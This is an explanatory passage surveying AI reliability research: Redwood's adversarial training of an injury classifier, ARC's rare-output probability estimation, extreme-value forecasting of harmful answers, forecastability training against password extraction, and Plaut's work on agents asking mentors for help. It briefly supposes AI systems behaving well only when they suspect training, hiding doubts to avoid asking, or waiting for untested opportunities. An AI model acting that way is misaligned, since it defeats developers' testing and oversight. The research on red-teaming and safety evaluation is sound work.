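Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a deliberately simple task (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers counted any injury the classifier let through as a catastrophe.

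The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones, and contractors then used a tool that showed which words most affected the classifier's output and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier with the new examples added to its training data.

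Before adversarial training, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. After training, they took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant. One that fooled the first classifier plainly implied that a character had lost a hand, while one of the worst in a sample that fooled the final classifier only hinted at an earlier death.

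Random testing would not have revealed this improvement. In about 100,000 new examples, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the first and last classifiers each missed two injuries, and an intermediate version missed three. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340, so the test could not have detected even a large difference between the classifiers.

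Attack times are also a limited measure of safety. An attacker can still succeed in a short time if an attack takes 26 minutes, and the time is weak evidence of how often the classifier would fail on ordinary stories. The researchers also attacked the classifiers and, using different tactics, found more blatant failures than the contractors had. The classifier was small and is now old, but attackers of Go-playing programs also kept finding new weaknesses after each round of defence.

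Much of the filter's reliability came from a very cautious threshold, which rejected any continuation that scored above about 0.2 per cent. If the score were a calibrated probability, this threshold would imply that missing an injury is about 500 times as bad as rejecting a harmless sentence. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the quality of the stories barely changed because the other model could write another sentence, whereas few high-stakes decisions can be retried so easily.

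### Failures that a search can't find

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center [ARC], 2024) explains why adversarial training can miss rare triggers. Users may try things that the attackers used in training never considered, and some will search for failures with more resources than the developers had. A system with harmful goals might also behave well whenever it suspected it was in training. To avoid these problems, ARC, which Christiano founded, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding an input that causes one.

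It might be possible to estimate the probability of a rare failure without observing one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that produces one particular code is hopeless, but someone who knows how the network works can easily estimate that code's probability, because every code is about equally likely.

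ARC imagines a similar calculation for catastrophes. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 features of a network's internal state are active at once, and each is active 1 per cent of the time. If they are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if one unusual input switches on all 20, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on knowing how the features are related, and a rare emergency might activate them together.

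Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a given word would be a network's top prediction on random text of eight kinds, using about 65,000 runs. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To learn them, Wu and Hilton ran each network more than 4 billion times on each kind of text.

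The most accurate method was *importance sampling*, which generates inputs that make the rare output more likely, then weights them to correct for this. An input that is 1,000 times as common in the altered sample as in the original distribution counts for a thousandth as much. ARC's own approach models the network's internal numbers by splitting each recorded state into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs. This turns 65,000 samples into over 4 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. It was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

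Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same problem with a method that breaks a rare event into more common steps. If each of five steps has a 1 in 10 chance of following from the last, for example, the event has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. The new method was usually the most accurate when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method often did better because of its tendency to overestimate. A developer therefore needs to decide roughly how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before choosing how to measure the risk.

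Importance sampling can also help with larger models and realistic behaviour. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal numbers, sampled answers from it, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. But innocent changes in the wording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off for another. The method also works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original.

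In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported progress on its own approach. For a simple kind of network, its algorithm estimates the average output directly from the weights, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could sometimes estimate the probability of a rare event to within 30 per cent, even when the event was 100 times too rare for sampling to measure with the same amount of computation.

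These networks were untrained and had random weights. Training creates complicated relationships between a network's internal numbers, and the algorithm does not yet track these relationships. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who is again running ARC, estimates that it has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He also gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In 2014, he expected the usual techniques to be able to prevent dangerous gaps in an otherwise competent system.

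Even a perfect estimator would need a definition of catastrophe and a realistic range of inputs. ARC acknowledges that it does not know how to build a reliable detector of catastrophic actions. It also acknowledges that a model might wait for an opportunity that its developers never thought to include in that range. In that case, even a precise estimate would cover the wrong inputs.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

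Hydrologists estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to language models. For each of several hundred test queries, they measured the probability p that the model would respond in a given harmful way, even if it hadn't yet done so. They then converted p to a score,

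ψ = −log(−log p).

For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is nearly linear in that score when scores are high. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 0.01 per cent chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance. If p is this chance, each tenfold increase in queries reduces −log p by a quarter on the fitted line. A developer who had never observed a harmful answer could then forecast that the worst of 10,000 queries should have a chance of about 0.6 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 about 2 per cent.

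Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the risk from the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72 per cent of the time, but some forecasts were much further off, which raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. To save computation, most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, although smaller tests of harmful answers in general also gave accurate forecasts.

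The test queries came from the same distribution as the later queries, so the study measured the effect of scale without any distribution shift. The researchers note that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it, and either could make old queries a poor guide to new ones.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains that these forecasts usually err on the safe side, because extending a line fitted to the top few scores tends to give too high a forecast, whatever the model. But the forecast can be far too low if the test queries happen to miss a rare group of cases on which the model fails badly. A line fitted to the other cases doesn't reflect that group, just as training data without strong cyclones gave FourCastNet no basis for predicting one.

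In the first experiment, an agent learned to cross a small grid. Most grids had no traps, but about 1.5 in 1,000 were full of them. The small test set contained 0.15 trap-filled grids on average, so it usually had none, while the larger set simulating real use contained about three. In a second experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and a few prompts contained text that an algorithm had optimised to extract it.

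Schwarzer and Niekum then trained the models to fail more predictably. Their *forecastability loss* measures the gap between the forecast from a small set and the worst results in a larger one. At first, some models reduced this loss by getting worse at many tasks, since a model that fails often is easy to predict. So the researchers blocked any change that would directly raise the risk on a task.

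In the password game, this training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Training directly against leaks made the password just as safe, but it improved the forecast by less than 20-fold and changed the model's ordinary behaviour much more. On the grids, the worst regret fell by more than two-thirds.

These results are encouraging for failures that developers already know about. The passwords used for evaluation were new to the model, but the training examples included the same kind of attack, and the trap-filled grids likewise came from a distribution that the researchers had designed. The training can't correct behavior in kinds of rare situations that nobody has sampled.

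### Asking for help

A system that could recognise unfamiliar cases and hold back might not need to respond correctly to all of them. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an otherwise empty counter and then finds a vase in the way. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or unimportant, and a better learning algorithm could not work this out, so either someone has to tell the robot or it has to leave the vase alone.

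Plaut and colleagues have studied when this kind of caution comes with a guarantee. Trial and error can't provide one if mistakes are permanent. In Plaut's simplest example, an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and the other to 0 forever. No algorithm can reliably do well, because nothing indicates which action is which.

This changes when the agent can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation. In one theorem, the agent asks mainly when the situation is far from any it has seen before. Over T steps, both the number of requests and the agent's regret compared with the mentor grow more slowly than T. If requests grew with the square root of T, for example, the agent might ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million.

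The bound on regret also limits permanent errors. An agent with a fixed chance ε of falling into the bad state at the start would lose about ε × T in reward. The theorem rules out losses that grow in proportion to T, so the chance must shrink as T grows. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the chance is acceptable over any particular period, and an agent that matches its mentor will also make the mentor's mistakes.

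The main assumption is that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to others, but less reliably the less similar they are. The agent must also be able to measure this similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

A second theorem applies without a mentor. At each step, the agent either uses the policy it learned in training or abstains, which always earns 0. Situations arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and the policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar one. The reward can become very negative, but only gradually as situations get further from that one. If it starts at 1 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, it cannot be negative within a distance of 0.5, but it could be −5 at a distance of 3. The agent tries the policy near the most familiar situation, abstains far away, and slowly extends the region it explores. Its regret compared with the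 best possible choices again grows more slowly than T.

Gradual decline is a reasonable assumption for many physical quantities, but not for every high-stakes decision. In Go, a single stone can turn a winning position into a losing one. A patient with a history of asthma can look much like one without it but need completely different care.

### Does the system know when to ask?

The experiments show that it is hard to recognise when help is needed. Plaut's group used CoinRun, the game in which trained agents ran past the coin to the end of the level. They gave the agent a mentor who took over for the rest of the level when asked, and compared several rules for deciding when to ask.

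The more sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Asking when the agent's preferred action had a low probability worked better, as did asking with a small, fixed probability at every step, which mostly affects levels that are taking a long time. The fixed-probability rule helps only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, the request would often come too late.

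An agent may pursue the wrong goal with high confidence. The CoinRun agent was good at running to the right, so its confidence in each jump revealed little about whether it should be going that way. A system with the right goal can also be overconfident when it misjudges what is likely. KataGo put its chance of winning above 99 per cent while its stones were in danger of being captured, and chatbots that underestimated psychiatric emergencies reported high confidence every time.

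A language model's probabilities can help predict its errors. Plaut's group tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets. The models trained for conversation were poorly calibrated, but they still tended to give higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones, especially the more capable models. As with the triage models, developers could therefore use a sample of checked answers to set a threshold for asking, as long as new questions resemble the sample.

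The group also gave 12 language models permission to quit. The models worked through 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as email and web browsing, and another model scored the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. With precise instructions on when to stop, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. This is a large benefit from a few sentences of instruction, but Plaut notes that the study didn't test a prompt that simply told the models to be careful, so the benefit might have nothing to do with quitting.

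Frequent false alarms are another problem when dangerous cases are rare. Suppose one case in 100,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary cases. In a million cases, it will flag 9 or 10 dangerous ones and about 10,000 ordinary ones, or roughly 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Asking a person to approve every flagged case is still worthwhile if a missed danger is more than about 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary request. But that person has to stay alert through the false alarms, and may start to approve requests without reading them.

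### Who answers, and how soon?

Asking for help works only if the helper knows better than the system. A robot's owner knows whether the vase matters, and an experienced surgeon can take over from a surgical robot that meets unusual anatomy. But most of the bail judges in the study of overrides made worse decisions when they departed from the algorithm, and a doctor facing a new disease may have no more relevant experience than the model does. In such cases, the helper may be useful mainly for weighing the consequences, since people can say how bad they think a missed emergency would be even when they can't say how likely one is.

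Plaut's approach also depends on the agent being cooperative. Plaut accepts that an agent with a harmful goal would hide its doubts and avoid asking, so this caution has to be part of how the agent learns its goal. He suggests designing agents to be uncertain about their true objective, which would give them a reason to ask. An agent that had already settled on the wrong objective would not have that reason.

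Asking for help also takes time. A chatbot can ask a patient another question, but a car travelling at 100 km/h covers almost 280 metres if a remote operator takes ten seconds to respond. Until then, the car needs a fallback that is safe in a situation it can't interpret. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but can be deadly on a freeway. In the second theorem, abstaining always earns 0, but in an emergency department a patient can get worse while the system waits. Designers have to choose the fallback in advance, so they need to know something about the emergencies it is meant for.
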